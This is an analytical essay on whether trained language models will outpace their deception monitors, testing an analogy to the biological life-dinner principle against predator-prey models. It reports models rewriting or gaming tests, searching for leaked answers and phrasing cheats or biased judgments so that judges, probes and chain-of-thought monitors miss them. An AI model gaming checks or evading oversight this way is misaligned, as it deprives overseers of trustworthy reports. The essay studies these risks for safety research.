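# Asymmetric selection pressure between trained models and their deception monitors

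## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use monitors, meaning any automated system that reads a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity and flags suspected deception or cheating. One worry about monitors draws on the life-dinner principle from evolutionary biology, which holds that prey tend to stay ahead of their predators because prey that lose an encounter die, while predators that lose one only miss a meal. Training adjusts a model hundreds or thousands of times, whereas people revise its monitors only occasionally. If this difference in frequency has the same effect as the difference in stakes between prey and predator, models should come to evade their monitors faster than developers can repair the monitors.

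Suppose a company is training a model to write programs. It gives the model a problem and scores the resulting code by whether it passes a set of tests. On a hard problem, the model may produce code that rewrites the tests so that they always pass. Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and cheats often show up there in plain words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several large AI companies, gives "Let's hack" as an example. So the company has a second model read the reasoning, and takes points off whenever it reports a cheat. Training now favours honest solutions, but it also favours cheats that leave no trace in the reasoning, an outcome that researchers at OpenAI have reported. The second model does not change during this training.

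Cheating by coding models is common. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, lists the known tricks: changing or deleting the tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, and exiting early with a success signal. Gui gave current coding models twenty hard tasks from three large open-source projects, after removing the later fixes from each project's history and cutting off network access. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the history and then across the rest of the disk. They rarely did so on easy problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer had leaked. That seems plausible, but the experiment observed finished models, not their training.

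### How training changes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute probabilities for what comes next in a text. Training changes only the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

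The algorithm does this in gradient steps. For each parameter it estimates how much the expected reward would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. The full list of these estimates is the gradient. One step then moves every parameter a little in the direction that raises expected reward:

θ_new = θ_old + η · ∇J(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the expected reward, ∇J for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Computing the exact gradient would require every attempt the model could make, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample.

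Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems in this way. The model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step, and a run lasted 400 steps, for a total of about 100,000 attempts per run. Code that passed the tests earned 3 points, and code that only compiled earned half a point. The researchers left open a loophole that let the model redefine the function that ran the tests. Exploiting such a loophole to earn reward without doing the task is called reward hacking.

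The algorithm in that experiment scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem. Consider a made-up example that adds a monitor: passing the tests earns 1, failing earns 0, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1. Of sixteen attempts, twelve fail without cheating, two cheat and are flagged, one cheats without being flagged, and one solves the problem honestly. The flagged cheats end up with 0, the same as the failures. The honest solution and the unflagged cheat both get 1, against an average of 0.125, so the gradient step makes both more likely. If the problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, only the unflagged cheat scores above average. The step can reinforce a way of evading the monitor only if at least one attempt in the sample happens to use it.

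### What a monitor can read

The simplest monitor looks only at a model's outputs, meaning its answer, code and actions. The monitor is usually a second language model, often called a judge, with written instructions. Wong and colleagues used a judge much larger than the model being trained. Its instructions described the task and explained reward hacking in general terms, without mentioning the loophole. The judge gave a score from 0 to 10, and they set the cut-off so that about one honest answer in twenty would be falsely flagged.

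A chain-of-thought monitor reads the model's reasoning as well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it might work. First, current models can carry out a long chain of dependent steps only by writing down intermediate results, so some of their real reasoning has to appear in the text when a task is hard enough. Second, models tend to write down their reasoning even on easier tasks, where they don't need to, though this tendency could change. The reasoning is also informative partly because developers have usually not optimized it directly. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look innocent.

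The third kind of monitor reads the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to detect a property such as deception. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes probes and instructed language models as the two common ways of using one AI system to watch another. A probe takes little compute to run and does not rely on what the model writes, but it works only if the activations keep roughly the form they had when developers trained it.

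How well a monitor can detect misbehaviour depends on both the monitor and the model. The model's contribution is called its monitorability, meaning how detectable its misbehaviour is from what the monitor can read.

Wong and colleagues switched off written reasoning in their coding model, so their experiment covers only judges and probes. They subtracted points whenever the monitor flagged the model, but most runs still ended in reward hacking. A block of explanation followed the code in 5% of cheats with no monitor and 29% with the judge, while printouts of labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge made more mistakes when either feature was present, but the correlations were tiny, around −0.03, so neither feature explains much of what the judge missed. This is evasion as the argument uses the term, meaning continued misbehaviour in a form the monitor no longer flags. It developed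 while the model was updated 400 times and the judge stayed fixed.

### Four premises

The general argument can be put as follows.

1. In an arms race between two adapting sides, the side under stronger selection tends to win.
2. More frequent updates amount to stronger selection.
3. Training steps push the model towards evading its monitors.
4. Developers revise monitors seldom, and the revisions do not make up the lost ground.

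If all four hold, evasion improves faster than detection. Several authors have made parts of this argument, but it does not seem to have a standard published version.

The argument is most vulnerable in its use of "stronger selection", which has to mean the same thing in the biology and in the claim about updates. The life-dinner principle is about how much each side loses in a single encounter, whereas the claim about AI is about how many times each side changes. More changes don't necessarily mean stronger selection. A model might go through ten thousand training steps in which the monitor's verdict barely affects the reward, while its developers replace the monitor once with a far better one. Without a reason to treat the number of changes as a measure of selection strength, the biology gives the AI claim little support beyond terminology.

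The claim about training steps is empirical, and it depends on how developers use the monitor. If a flag lowers the reward, training does push the model as in the worked example, but towards honest solutions as much as hidden cheats. Which of them gains more depends on how often each occurs. If developers only read the flags and don't change the reward, the reward doesn't directly push the model towards evasion, though some pressure could still come from elsewhere.

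The fourth premise conflates how often a monitor is revised with how much each revision achieves. The revision interval, the number of training steps between one revision of a monitor and the next, measures only frequency. A long interval does no harm if each revision recovers everything the model gained since the last one, and frequent revisions help little if each patches a single trick. So counting updates on either side does not settle whether the monitor keeps up with the model.

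The conclusion depends on all four premises. If one is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the model to outpace its monitor. The monitor could still become less effective for reasons unrelated to any competition between the two, for example because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### The model as prey, the monitor as predator

The analogy treats the model as prey and the monitor as predator. An encounter is one attempt by the model at a task, which the monitor reads. A capture is a flag that reduces the model's reward, and a missed meal is a cheat that the monitor misses. Variation among prey corresponds to variation among sampled attempts. A prey generation corresponds to a gradient step, and a predator generation corresponds to the time between revisions of the monitor.

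Ferrara (2026) makes much of the same argument in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*. The title refers to the software that Volkswagen's diesel cars used to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it, and Ferrara argues that models can acquire something similar without anyone installing it. Just as pressure from predators leads prey to evolve camouflage and distraction displays, training that rewards good results under evaluation will reinforce concealment where it improves those results. Ferrara calls the analogy structural and says it does not imply that AI systems have biological fitness. Ferrara uses it to explain why concealment would arise, which is a weaker claim than predicting which side would win.

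Training resembles natural selection only loosely. Natural selection works on a population in which some individuals leave more offspring than others, while training adjusts one model. The model's attempts are samples from a single set of parameters, which each training step shifts, rather than rival organisms that survive or die. Developers do something closer to selection among variants when they compare whole training runs and keep what worked. Korbak and colleagues are referring to this when they warn that using a chain-of-thought monitor to find and patch loopholes might put "evolutionary pressure" on the reasoning across multiple runs, even if no single run penalises it.

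The predator's side of the analogy fits less well. A monitor does not reproduce, and it loses nothing when it misses a cheat. Any pressure on it comes through the people who maintain it, and they have to notice the miss first. A fox goes hungry when a hare escapes, but a monitor does not report the cheats it misses. That would make the imbalance worse than the biological one. However, developers can study a failure, anticipate the next one and redesign a monitor from scratch, none of which evolution can do for a fox. They also set the penalty for being flagged, and therefore the stakes of each encounter.

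Developers also don't have to keep the monitor fixed. In a generative adversarial network, an older technique for producing images, one network generates pictures and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Standard training alternates between updating the two. A language model changes faster than its monitor because of how developers currently work.

The analogy does hold up well for intent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues generally that deception in nature comes from selection, not malice. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish between a stick insect, whose body misleads birds whatever the insect does, an opossum that plays dead by reflex, and a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. They apply the distinction to a model that Farquhar and colleagues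 trained to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned this, but Smith and colleagues think a learned reflex is more likely in such a narrow setting.

Gradient steps can produce either planned or reflexive deception, and the four premises apply to both. The distinction matters more for evaluating evidence. Smith and colleagues want detectors for planned deception, and they point out that the two kinds may have little in common inside the model. An experiment in which a small model drifts into phrasing that its judge overlooks therefore tests the claim about training steps quite directly, but it provides much less evidence about a capable model that sets out to deceive.

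### The nearest published position

The closest thing to the full argument in print is *AI Deception* (2025), a long survey by a team led from Peking University. It too sets intent aside, building on the theory of animal signals. A signal counts as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief out of line with the signaller's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits the signaller, actually or potentially. On this definition the receiver can be a scoring program, and the survey counts tampering with unit tests as deception. (The definition is not quite as free of mental vocabulary as its authors intend, because it still refers to what the signaller believes.)

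The survey then describes a "deception cycle". Deception emerges when a model has the incentive and capability to deceive and a situation triggers it. Developers respond by detecting the behaviour, evaluating it and trying to remove it. Those responses change the conditions under which deception next emerges. Mitigations act as selection pressures, models develop more covert forms of deception, and the two sides enter a co-evolutionary arms race in which a static defence will not be enough for long.

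That covers the claim that training pushes models towards evasion, and nearly covers the claim about static monitors. The survey states the first claim more strongly than the mechanism warrants. It presents alignment work as a catalyst for more sophisticated deception, but a penalty on detected cheating also rewards honest solutions wherever the model can find them. The prediction that the model gets ahead depends entirely on comparing how fast the two sides adapt, and the survey's description of the cycle doesn't include those rates. Without them, there is no reason to expect the model to win rather than the defender, or to expect either to win at all.

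## The life-dinner principle in biology

The idea that the side under stronger selection tends to win an arms race goes back to *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979). In such a race, each side's adaptations change the selection pressure on the other, so faster foxes lead to faster rabbits and vice versa. Dawkins and Krebs suggested that one thing that could tip the race was a difference in how strongly selection acts on the two sides. They called this the life-dinner principle, after a fable of Aesop's in which the rabbit outruns the fox because the fox "is only running for his dinner".

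Dawkins and Krebs explained the mechanism in terms of mutations, in a passage reproduced in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*. A fox with a mutation that makes it slightly slow loses a few more chases than other foxes and eats a little less, but it may still raise cubs, some of which will inherit the mutation. A slow rabbit that loses a chase has no more young. Dawkins and Krebs therefore expected such mutations to last longer among foxes than among rabbits, and rabbits to gain an advantage over many generations.

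Dawkins and Krebs accepted that a fox that keeps losing will starve, but replied that such foxes "may get some reproduction in first" (quoted in McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024, *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*). The same is true of rabbits. A slow rabbit goes on breeding until a fox finds it, and if foxes are few, that may take most of its natural life. A proper comparison would have to show how much slowness shortens the breeding life of each species, and the fable doesn't include that information.

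The life-dinner argument has two steps. The first is that the side that loses more in each encounter is under stronger selection, and the second is that the side under stronger selection leads the race. Premise 1 of the argument about monitors is only the second step. But much of the premise's intuitive appeal comes from the rabbit and the fox, so it matters whether both steps hold for them.

### Rare enemies

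Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) introduced the rare-enemy principle, which holds that a species adapts little to an enemy its members seldom meet. If foxes are scarce, most rabbits never have to outrun one, so a rabbit's speed rarely affects how many young it leaves. But every fox has to keep catching prey. Selection could therefore be weaker on the rabbits than on the foxes, even though losing a chase is far worse for the rabbit.

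The usual illustration is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise its young. A cuckoo chick that fails to fool its hosts dies, so all of a living cuckoo's ancestors succeeded, whereas many reed warblers, one of the host species, descend from birds that never had a cuckoo in the nest. Each encounter puts the cuckoo's life at stake but only a brood for the warbler, so the life-dinner and rare-enemy principles both favour the cuckoo. The example is less helpful for predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits, where the two principles favour opposite sides because the animal with more to lose in each encounter usually has fewer encounters.

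Dawkins and Krebs had hoped that the idea of an arms race would help explain why hosts are so good at spotting cuckoo eggs and so bad at spotting cuckoo chicks. *Arms Races and Manipulation, Part II* (2006), a blogger's notes on the relevant chapter of Dawkins's 1982 book, gives the explanation. A warbler that throws out a cuckoo egg gains a whole breeding cycle. One that abandons a nearly grown cuckoo gains a few days at most, probably too late to breed again. So selection acts strongly on one decision and weakly on another, in the same bird and against the same enemy. (Dawkins also thought the chick's huge gape might work on its foster parents rather like a drug.)

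Slave-making ants are another example. They raid other colonies and carry off larvae and pupae, which grow up to work for them. The captured workers do not reproduce, so a mutation that made them stop working in a foreign nest could not spread through their own offspring. Raids are also too infrequent to destroy the raided colonies. The victims are therefore under little pressure to evolve a defence, and the slave-makers win the arms race.

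How far rarity protects an enemy depends on how much the defence against it harms the defender. Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, models brood parasites and their hosts, and points out that a bird that ejects suspicious eggs will sometimes eject one of its own, even when there are no cuckoos around. Suppose, for illustration, that a host loses 2% of its young on average to such mistakes, while ejecting a cuckoo egg saves the entire brood. Selection then favours ejecting eggs only if cuckoos visit more than about 2% of nests. If hosts never lost their own eggs this way, selection would favour the defence however rare cuckoos were. Rarity therefore weakens selection for a defence, but stops it from spreading only if the defence also does some harm. The same should hold for trained models. If a phrasing gets a cheat past the judge without otherwise reducing reward, training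 would favour it even if flags were infrequent.

Britton also has a different explanation for why warblers fail to reject cuckoo chicks. In the model, rejecting eggs or rejecting chicks would each benefit warblers on its own at some densities of cuckoos, but once warblers reject eggs, cuckoo chicks never become common enough for a defence against them to be worthwhile. In Australia, by contrast, superb fairy-wrens accept the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo but sometimes desert the nest once the chick has thrown out their young. The breeding season there is longer and the wrens' eggs hatch sooner, so a pair that deserts has a better chance of raising another brood. This fits Dawkins's general point that the benefit at each stage matters, but the result also depends on which defences the host already has.

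### What low success rates can show

People often cite the life-dinner principle to explain why predators fail so often. *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma* (Humphreys and Ruxton, 2020) gives several examples. One species of sea star catches and eats less than 2% of the moving prey it targets, and two kinds of pitcher plant capture 1–2% of the insects that visit them. Even lions usually succeed in less than half of their hunts after detecting prey. Stronger selection on prey would lead to roughly this pattern, but so could several other causes, and there are some good reasons to doubt that selection on prey is stronger.

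Peter Abrams raised the most direct objection in 1986. As Humphreys and Ruxton summarise it, a predator that catches prey too rarely also dies, just more slowly than prey that is caught. Abrams also noted that better defences may leave more prey alive, so predators meet prey more often. A fox might then lose a larger share of its chases without eating any less. In that case, a low success rate would be a poor measure of how the fox was doing, and the rabbits' improvement need not put pressure on foxes to improve in return.

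A 2009 paper by Carlsson, Sarnelle and Strayer, which Humphreys and Ruxton also discuss, says the imbalance in selection should depend on how much of the prey's mortality the predator causes and how much of the predator's diet the prey provides. If the predator is the main killer of a species it eats only occasionally, selection will be stronger on the prey. If the prey is the predator's staple but mostly dies of other causes, selection will be stronger on the predator. The life-dinner story covers only the first case.

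Brodie and Brodie (1999) thought predators and prey were unlikely to coevolve unless the prey were dangerous. Their best-known example is the rough-skinned newt, which carries a nerve poison called tetrodotoxin, and the garter snakes that eat it. A snake that attacks a newt too poisonous for it risks its life, not just its dinner. Williams, Hanifin and colleagues say in *Tetrodotoxin(TTX) Affects Survival Probability of Rough Skinned Newts* that such lethal defences can correct the imbalance that the life-dinner principle suggests. In a wider review, *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) similarly expect unequal selection to limit sustained coevolution in many predator–prey pairs, with dangerous prey as an important exception.

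The newts also fit poorly with the rare-enemy principle. Brodie told Bay Nature, a Californian magazine, that newts make up perhaps 1–2% of the snakes' diet where there are good data, and that this makes it hard to understand how selection could have produced such resistance. The article suggests that snakes may go through periods of scarcity when eating newts keeps them from starving. If so, a few encounters in a bad year may matter much more than the rest, which makes the average number of encounters a poor guide to selection. This explanation seems reasonable but is speculative.

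Humphreys and Ruxton's own alternative does not involve evolutionary lag at all. They imagine a chase that reaches a fork, where the prey can take a safe path or a risky one. On the safe path the predator always follows and catches the prey with probability Cs. On the risky path the terrain kills the prey with probability Ca, and if the predator follows, it independently catches the prey with probability Cp. The predator gains B from eating the prey, whichever way it died, but following down the risky path costs Q on average through injury. So it should follow only if

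B · (Ca + Cp − Ca·Cp) > Q

Suppose Cs is 0.5, Ca is 0.1 and Cp is 0.3. The bracket comes to 0.37, so a predator should give up whenever the expected loss from injury exceeds 37% of the meal's value. The prey then has a 10% risk of death on the risky path, compared with 50% on the safe one. It escapes far more often even though both animals are behaving optimally and neither species has fallen behind the other.

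Humphreys and Ruxton offer this as a theoretical possibility and have not shown that it explains the escapes in nature. Even so, it makes low success rates weaker evidence of which side is winning. Similarly, a monitor's low recall (the share of actual misbehaviour it flags) can result from a trade-off that developers chose. If Wong and colleagues had allowed their judge fewer false alarms, it would have missed more cheats without any change in the model.

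### How strong selection is on each side

McLean and colleagues turned the verbal arguments into a mathematical model. Its central quantity is selection strength, which here means the proportional increase in an animal's lifespan for a small improvement in how its encounters turn out. The model uses the following symbols:

- Nx and Ny are the numbers of prey and predators.
- a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time.
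- p is the probability that an attack ends in a kill.
- μx and μy are the baseline death rates of prey and predators, from causes unrelated to their encounters with each other.
- b is the predators' sensitivity to starvation, so a low b means that they can survive many failures.

Both populations stay at a constant size because the offspring of a living animal replaces each one that dies. An animal that lives longer has more chances to leave offspring this way, so its expected lifespan can serve as a measure of its fitness, W. If the risk of death does not change with age, expected lifespan is one divided by the death rate.

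The predators together make a·Ny attacks per unit of time. They choose their targets at random among Nx prey, so each prey animal faces a·Ny/Nx attacks, of which a fraction p are fatal. Adding the baseline death rate gives an expected lifespan of

Wx = 1 / (μx + a·p·Ny/Nx)

Prey benefit when p falls. Selection strength on the prey, Sx, is therefore the rate at which Wx rises as p falls, divided by Wx itself:

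Sx = −(dWx/dp) / Wx = a·Ny / (μx·Nx + a·p·Ny)

For predators, the "dinner" half of the principle enters through starvation. A predator makes a·p kills per unit of time, and the model sets its rate of death from starvation at b/(a·p). When kills are frequent, one failure more or less barely matters, but the risk climbs steeply as kills become rare. This gives

Wy = 1 / (μy + b/(a·p))

Predators benefit when p rises, so this time there is no minus sign:

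Sy = (dWy/dp) / Wy = b / (b·p + μy·a·p²)

The life-dinner principle requires Sx to be larger than Sy. Multiplying out the two fractions and cancelling the term a·b·p·Ny, which appears on both sides, leaves the condition

b < (a·p)² · (Ny/Nx) · (μy/μx)

This agrees with Dawkins and Krebs in one respect. Selection is stronger on the prey when b is low enough, meaning that predators can miss many dinners without much harm. But the threshold for b depends on six other quantities, and the ratio Ny/Nx is usually well below one because prey normally outnumber their predators.

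A numerical example shows how much the ratio of prey to predators matters. Suppose each predator makes one attack per unit of time (a = 1) and succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), with b = 0.1 and both baseline death rates equal to 1. With equal numbers of predators and prey, Sx is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and Sy is 0.1/(0.05 + 0.25), or 0.33. Reducing p by one percentage point would lengthen a prey animal's expected life by about 0.67%, while raising it by one point would lengthen a predator's by about 0.33%. Selection is therefore twice as strong on the prey, as the life-dinner principle predicts. With ten prey per predator, Sx drops to 1/(10 + 0.5), or 0.095, while Sy stays at 0.33.

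| Prey per predator | Attacks on each prey animal per unit of time | Selection on prey (Sx) | Selection on predators (Sy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.33 |

The order reverses at only 2.5 prey per predator, although the individual encounter is the same in every row. A prey animal that loses dies, while a predator that loses only misses a meal.

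Each selection strength can be rewritten as 1/p multiplied by the share of that side's deaths that comes from the encounters, meaning deaths from this predator for prey and deaths from starvation for predators. Since 1/p is the same for both, selection is stronger on the side with the larger share. In the example, at equal numbers, predators cause a third of prey deaths and starvation causes a sixth of predator deaths. At ten to one, predators cause less than 5% of prey deaths, while starvation still causes a sixth of predator deaths. Carlsson, Sarnelle and Strayer had proposed a similar rule in words.

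Other causes of death therefore matter as much as the numbers of animals. A rabbit that will probably die of disease within the year gains little from outrunning foxes. If the baseline death rate of prey is five times that of predators, selection in this example is stronger on predators even at equal numbers. If it is a fifth of the predators' rate, selection stays stronger on prey until there are 12.5 prey per predator.

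The model also applies to Dawkins and Krebs's reply that a fox can fail in a hunt and still breed. If predators succeed in only one attack out of ten, and predators and prey are equal in number, starvation causes half of predator deaths. Selection on predators then rises to 5, compared with 0.91 on prey. Some of these foxes do breed before they starve, but a slightly better hunter breeds for much longer. The principle therefore applies least well to inefficient predators, the ones people most often use it to explain.

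These results depend on strong simplifications. Population sizes are fixed, which rules out the increase in prey that Abrams described. There is only one species each of predator and prey, and the predators attack at random instead of picking out the sick or the young. McLean and colleagues also assume that a hungry predator does not hunt more often, and suspect that allowing this would make predators seem more abundant to their prey. Even so, one reasonable model in which the inference from stakes to selection fails is enough to show that the inference is unreliable in general.

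### When nothing else kills them

If both baseline death rates are zero, the condition for b no longer works, because it would involve dividing zero by zero. The two selection strengths have to be worked out again with μx = μy = 0. Everything except p then cancels:

Sx = a·Ny / (a·p·Ny) = 1/p

Sy = b / (b·p) = 1/p

With p = 0.5, both are 2. Selection is equally strong on the two sides, regardless of b and the number of prey per predator.

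In this case, a predator's expected lifespan is a·p/b, so a 1% rise in p lengthens it by 1%, whether the predator lives for two years or twenty. A predator with a very low b can survive a long run of failures and so lives longer, but it also needs a larger absolute gain to lengthen its life by the same proportion. For prey, expected lifespan is Nx/(a·p·Ny), so a 1% fall in p lengthens it by about 1%. The number of predators affects how long prey live, but not this proportion.

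This special case shows most clearly that the stakes of one encounter do not determine the strength of selection, since the stakes are still just as unequal but selection is exactly equal. It also shows that the rare-enemy principle depends on the prey having other causes of death. Rarity weakens an enemy's selection on its prey because those other causes account for more of the deaths. An enemy that an animal meets once in its lifetime still exerts strong selection if that meeting is the only way the animal ever dies.

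### Running speeds and the size of the lead

The side under stronger selection at a given moment may not win, because its advantage may shrink as the race goes on. To follow the race over time, McLean and colleagues built a second model in which animals have running speeds. Within each species, speeds follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of x̄ for prey or ȳ for predators. The faster animal wins any encounter, so p is 0.5 when the means are equal, below 0.5 when prey are faster on average, and above 0.5 when predators are.

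Let d be the predators' lead, ȳ − x̄. A small increase in the predators' mean speed raises p at a rate of

e^(−d²/4) / (2√π)

and a small increase in the prey's mean speed lowers p at exactly the same rate. The rate is 0.28 when the two species are equally fast. It falls to 0.10 when one leads by two units, and to 0.005 when one leads by four. So once either side is far ahead, becoming slightly faster does very little for anyone. If foxes are much faster than rabbits, a fox will catch a slightly improved rabbit anyway, and the rabbit's lifespan depends mainly on how long it has the luck not to meet one.

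Because this weakening is the same on both sides, it slows the race, but a species with an advantage could still keep pulling away more and more slowly. The lead can stop growing because the importance of p to each side changes. When the prey are ahead, predators make fewer kills, starvation causes more of their deaths, and selection on them increases relative to selection on the prey. When the predators are ahead, selection on the prey becomes relatively stronger. McLean and colleagues found numerically that the lead often settles at a stable size. Both species may continue to get faster, but at the same pace, so p stays constant.

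The earlier numbers give a rough estimate of where the race might settle if both species respond equally to equal selection. With a = 1 and equal baseline death rates, the lead stops changing when Sx = Sy, which happens when p equals the square root of b·Nx/Ny. For b = 0.1 and equal numbers of predators and prey, p is about 0.32, so the prey end up ahead but predators still succeed in almost a third of their attacks. At 2.5 prey per predator, p settles at 0.5 and neither side leads. At ten to one, it approaches 1. This calculation is cruder than the published analysis, which follows the two species over time, but in both, either species can end up ahead. In the published analysis, the species that ends up ahead is not always the one with the shorter generations.

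McLean and colleagues easily found conditions under which nearly every attack succeeds, but none under which nearly every attack fails. The life-dinner principle would not suggest this imbalance. Predators that almost never catch anything come under intense selection to improve, but prey that almost never survive an attack may not, as long as attacks are rare.

The stabilising effect depends on foxes going hungry, and monitoring may have no equivalent. The counterpart of p in training is the monitor's recall. If falling recall put growing pressure on developers to improve the monitor, recall might settle at an intermediate level instead of dropping towards zero. But that pressure may not arise unless developers have a way of noticing what the monitor misses.

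Real arms races also involve trade-offs, which McLean and colleagues leave out. In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), Dawkins explains that long, thin legs help a gazelle run but break more easily, and that resources used for muscle are not available for producing young. Where predators are few, the best compromise shifts towards shorter legs and more offspring. A side can therefore stop improving because the drawbacks of more speed outweigh the benefits, even if its opponent has not caught up.

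Brockhurst and colleagues describe experimental evidence of something like this in a bacterium and a virus that infects it. At first, the bacteria became steadily more resistant and the viruses steadily more infectious. After a long period this escalation stopped, apparently because resistance had reduced the bacteria's fitness so much that they were less able to keep responding to selection. Both continued to evolve, but specific forms of resistance and infectivity replaced one another without raising the overall level of either. When the same bacterium and virus evolved in soil, where resistance reduces fitness more, they never escalated.

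Dawkins and Krebs listed several possible outcomes of an arms race. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach its own optimum and keep the other from doing so. Both may reach a local optimum, as Dawkins and Krebs thought flowers and bees had done, or the race may cycle indefinitely. "Winning" could therefore mean driving the other lineage extinct or keeping a small permanent lead, which is much less alarming.

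### A tendency, other things being equal

McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle has some validity, but only as an "all else being equal" effect that other asymmetries easily override. They also cite food-web research finding that traits for catching food typically evolve much faster than traits for avoiding being eaten. This is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for prey, although a comparison across whole food webs cannot show what drives evolution in any particular pair of species.

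If predators and prey are equally numerous and have the same baseline death rate, selection is stronger on prey when b < (a·p)², meaning that predators starve at a lower rate than prey die from attacks. The fable seems to rest on this condition, and the principle is correct when it holds. But the principle fails for predators that rarely succeed, even if all else is equal, and it usually fails sooner when prey outnumber predators.

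Premise 1 holds up better than the life-dinner principle as a whole. If two species start equally fast and respond equally well to selection, the one under stronger selection will move ahead. The models do not support the further idea that its lead will keep growing, and equal response to selection is a substantial assumption. Brodie and Brodie pointed out that strong selection may use up the heritable variation a species needs to keep evolving, so the side under more pressure could evolve more slowly.

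It is a mistake to infer the strength of selection from how much an animal loses in one failed encounter, and the same mistake is easy to make about training. A developer could set an enormous penalty for being flagged and still put little pressure on the model to evade the monitor, if the monitor's verdict rarely affects the reward. A small penalty applied to nearly every attempt could have a much larger effect.

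## Selection strength, capacity to respond and speed of revision

Premise 2 of the argument about monitors, that more frequent updates amount to stronger selection, is false if taken literally, because selection strength describes a single update. A thousand updates under weak selection may add up to a large change, but that also depends on other factors.

The word "pressure" tends to run together four quantities:

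| Quantity | Predators and prey | A model trained against a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of one encounter | A life or a meal | The reward lost to one flag |
| Selection strength | How much longer a slightly faster rabbit can expect to live | How much slightly better concealment raises expected reward |
| Capacity to respond | Heritable variation in speed | The learning rate and the variety among sampled attempts |
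| Updates per unit of time | Generations per century | Gradient steps per revision of the monitor |

Under roughly constant conditions, the total change is the product of the number of updates, the capacity to respond and the selection strength. Stakes matter only through their effect on selection strength, and the models of McLean and colleagues showed that the two are only loosely connected. Premise 2 would be more defensible as the claim that more frequent updates produce a larger response, other things being equal.

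*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) notes that related work often uses "selection strength" to mean how readily a learner changes strategy when another has a higher payoff. That is closer to a learning rate than to selection strength as defined here.

### Lande's equation and the gradient step

Biologists commonly describe the evolution of a continuous trait, such as running speed, with an equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s. It looks very much like the gradient step used in training:

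Δz̄ = G · ∇ ln W̄  (natural selection, per generation)

Δθ = η · ∇J  (training, per step)

In Lande's equation, z̄ is the mean trait and W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The selection gradient, ∇ ln W̄, is the proportional rise in mean fitness for a small rise in the mean trait. G is the heritable variance of the trait. With several traits, G is a matrix that also shows which traits tend to be inherited together, so selection for speed might also lengthen the legs. In the gradient step, the learning rate η replaces G, and the slope of expected reward replaces the selection gradient.

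Lande's equation is a special case of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and which is true of any population by definition:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here w is an individual's relative fitness, its number of surviving offspring divided by the average. The covariance term measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with leaving more offspring. The second term covers any average difference between parents and their offspring. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives Lande's equation from this by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes the second term, and that fitness changes roughly linearly with the trait over the range present in the population. The covariance then equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness.

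Suppose four rabbits run at 8, 10, 10 and 12 metres per second, with relative fitnesses of 0.8, 1, 1 and 1.2, and that their young inherit their speed exactly. The mean speed of the next generation is (6.4 + 10 + 10 + 14.4)/4, or 10.2, a gain of 0.2. Multiplying the variance in speed, which is 2, by the rise in fitness for each extra metre per second, which is 0.1, gives the same 0.2. If all four rabbits ran at 10 metres per second, the variance would be zero and speed would not change, however many foxes there were.

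Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts both equations into one general form:

change = M · f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance, and M scales the response in each direction. The bias b includes momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one, and ξ is random noise. For natural selection, M is the matrix of variances and covariances in the population. For a plain gradient step, it is the learning rate, applied equally to every parameter. Frank points out that M in evolution depends on whatever variation exists, while algorithm designers choose it.

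This difference matters for Brodie and Brodie's point that strong selection may use up heritable variation. A population then progresses more slowly until mutation restores the variation. Training does not deplete the learning rate in this way, but it can reduce the variety among a model's attempts. If the model comes to answer a problem in nearly the same way every time, an algorithm that compares attempts has few differences to learn from.

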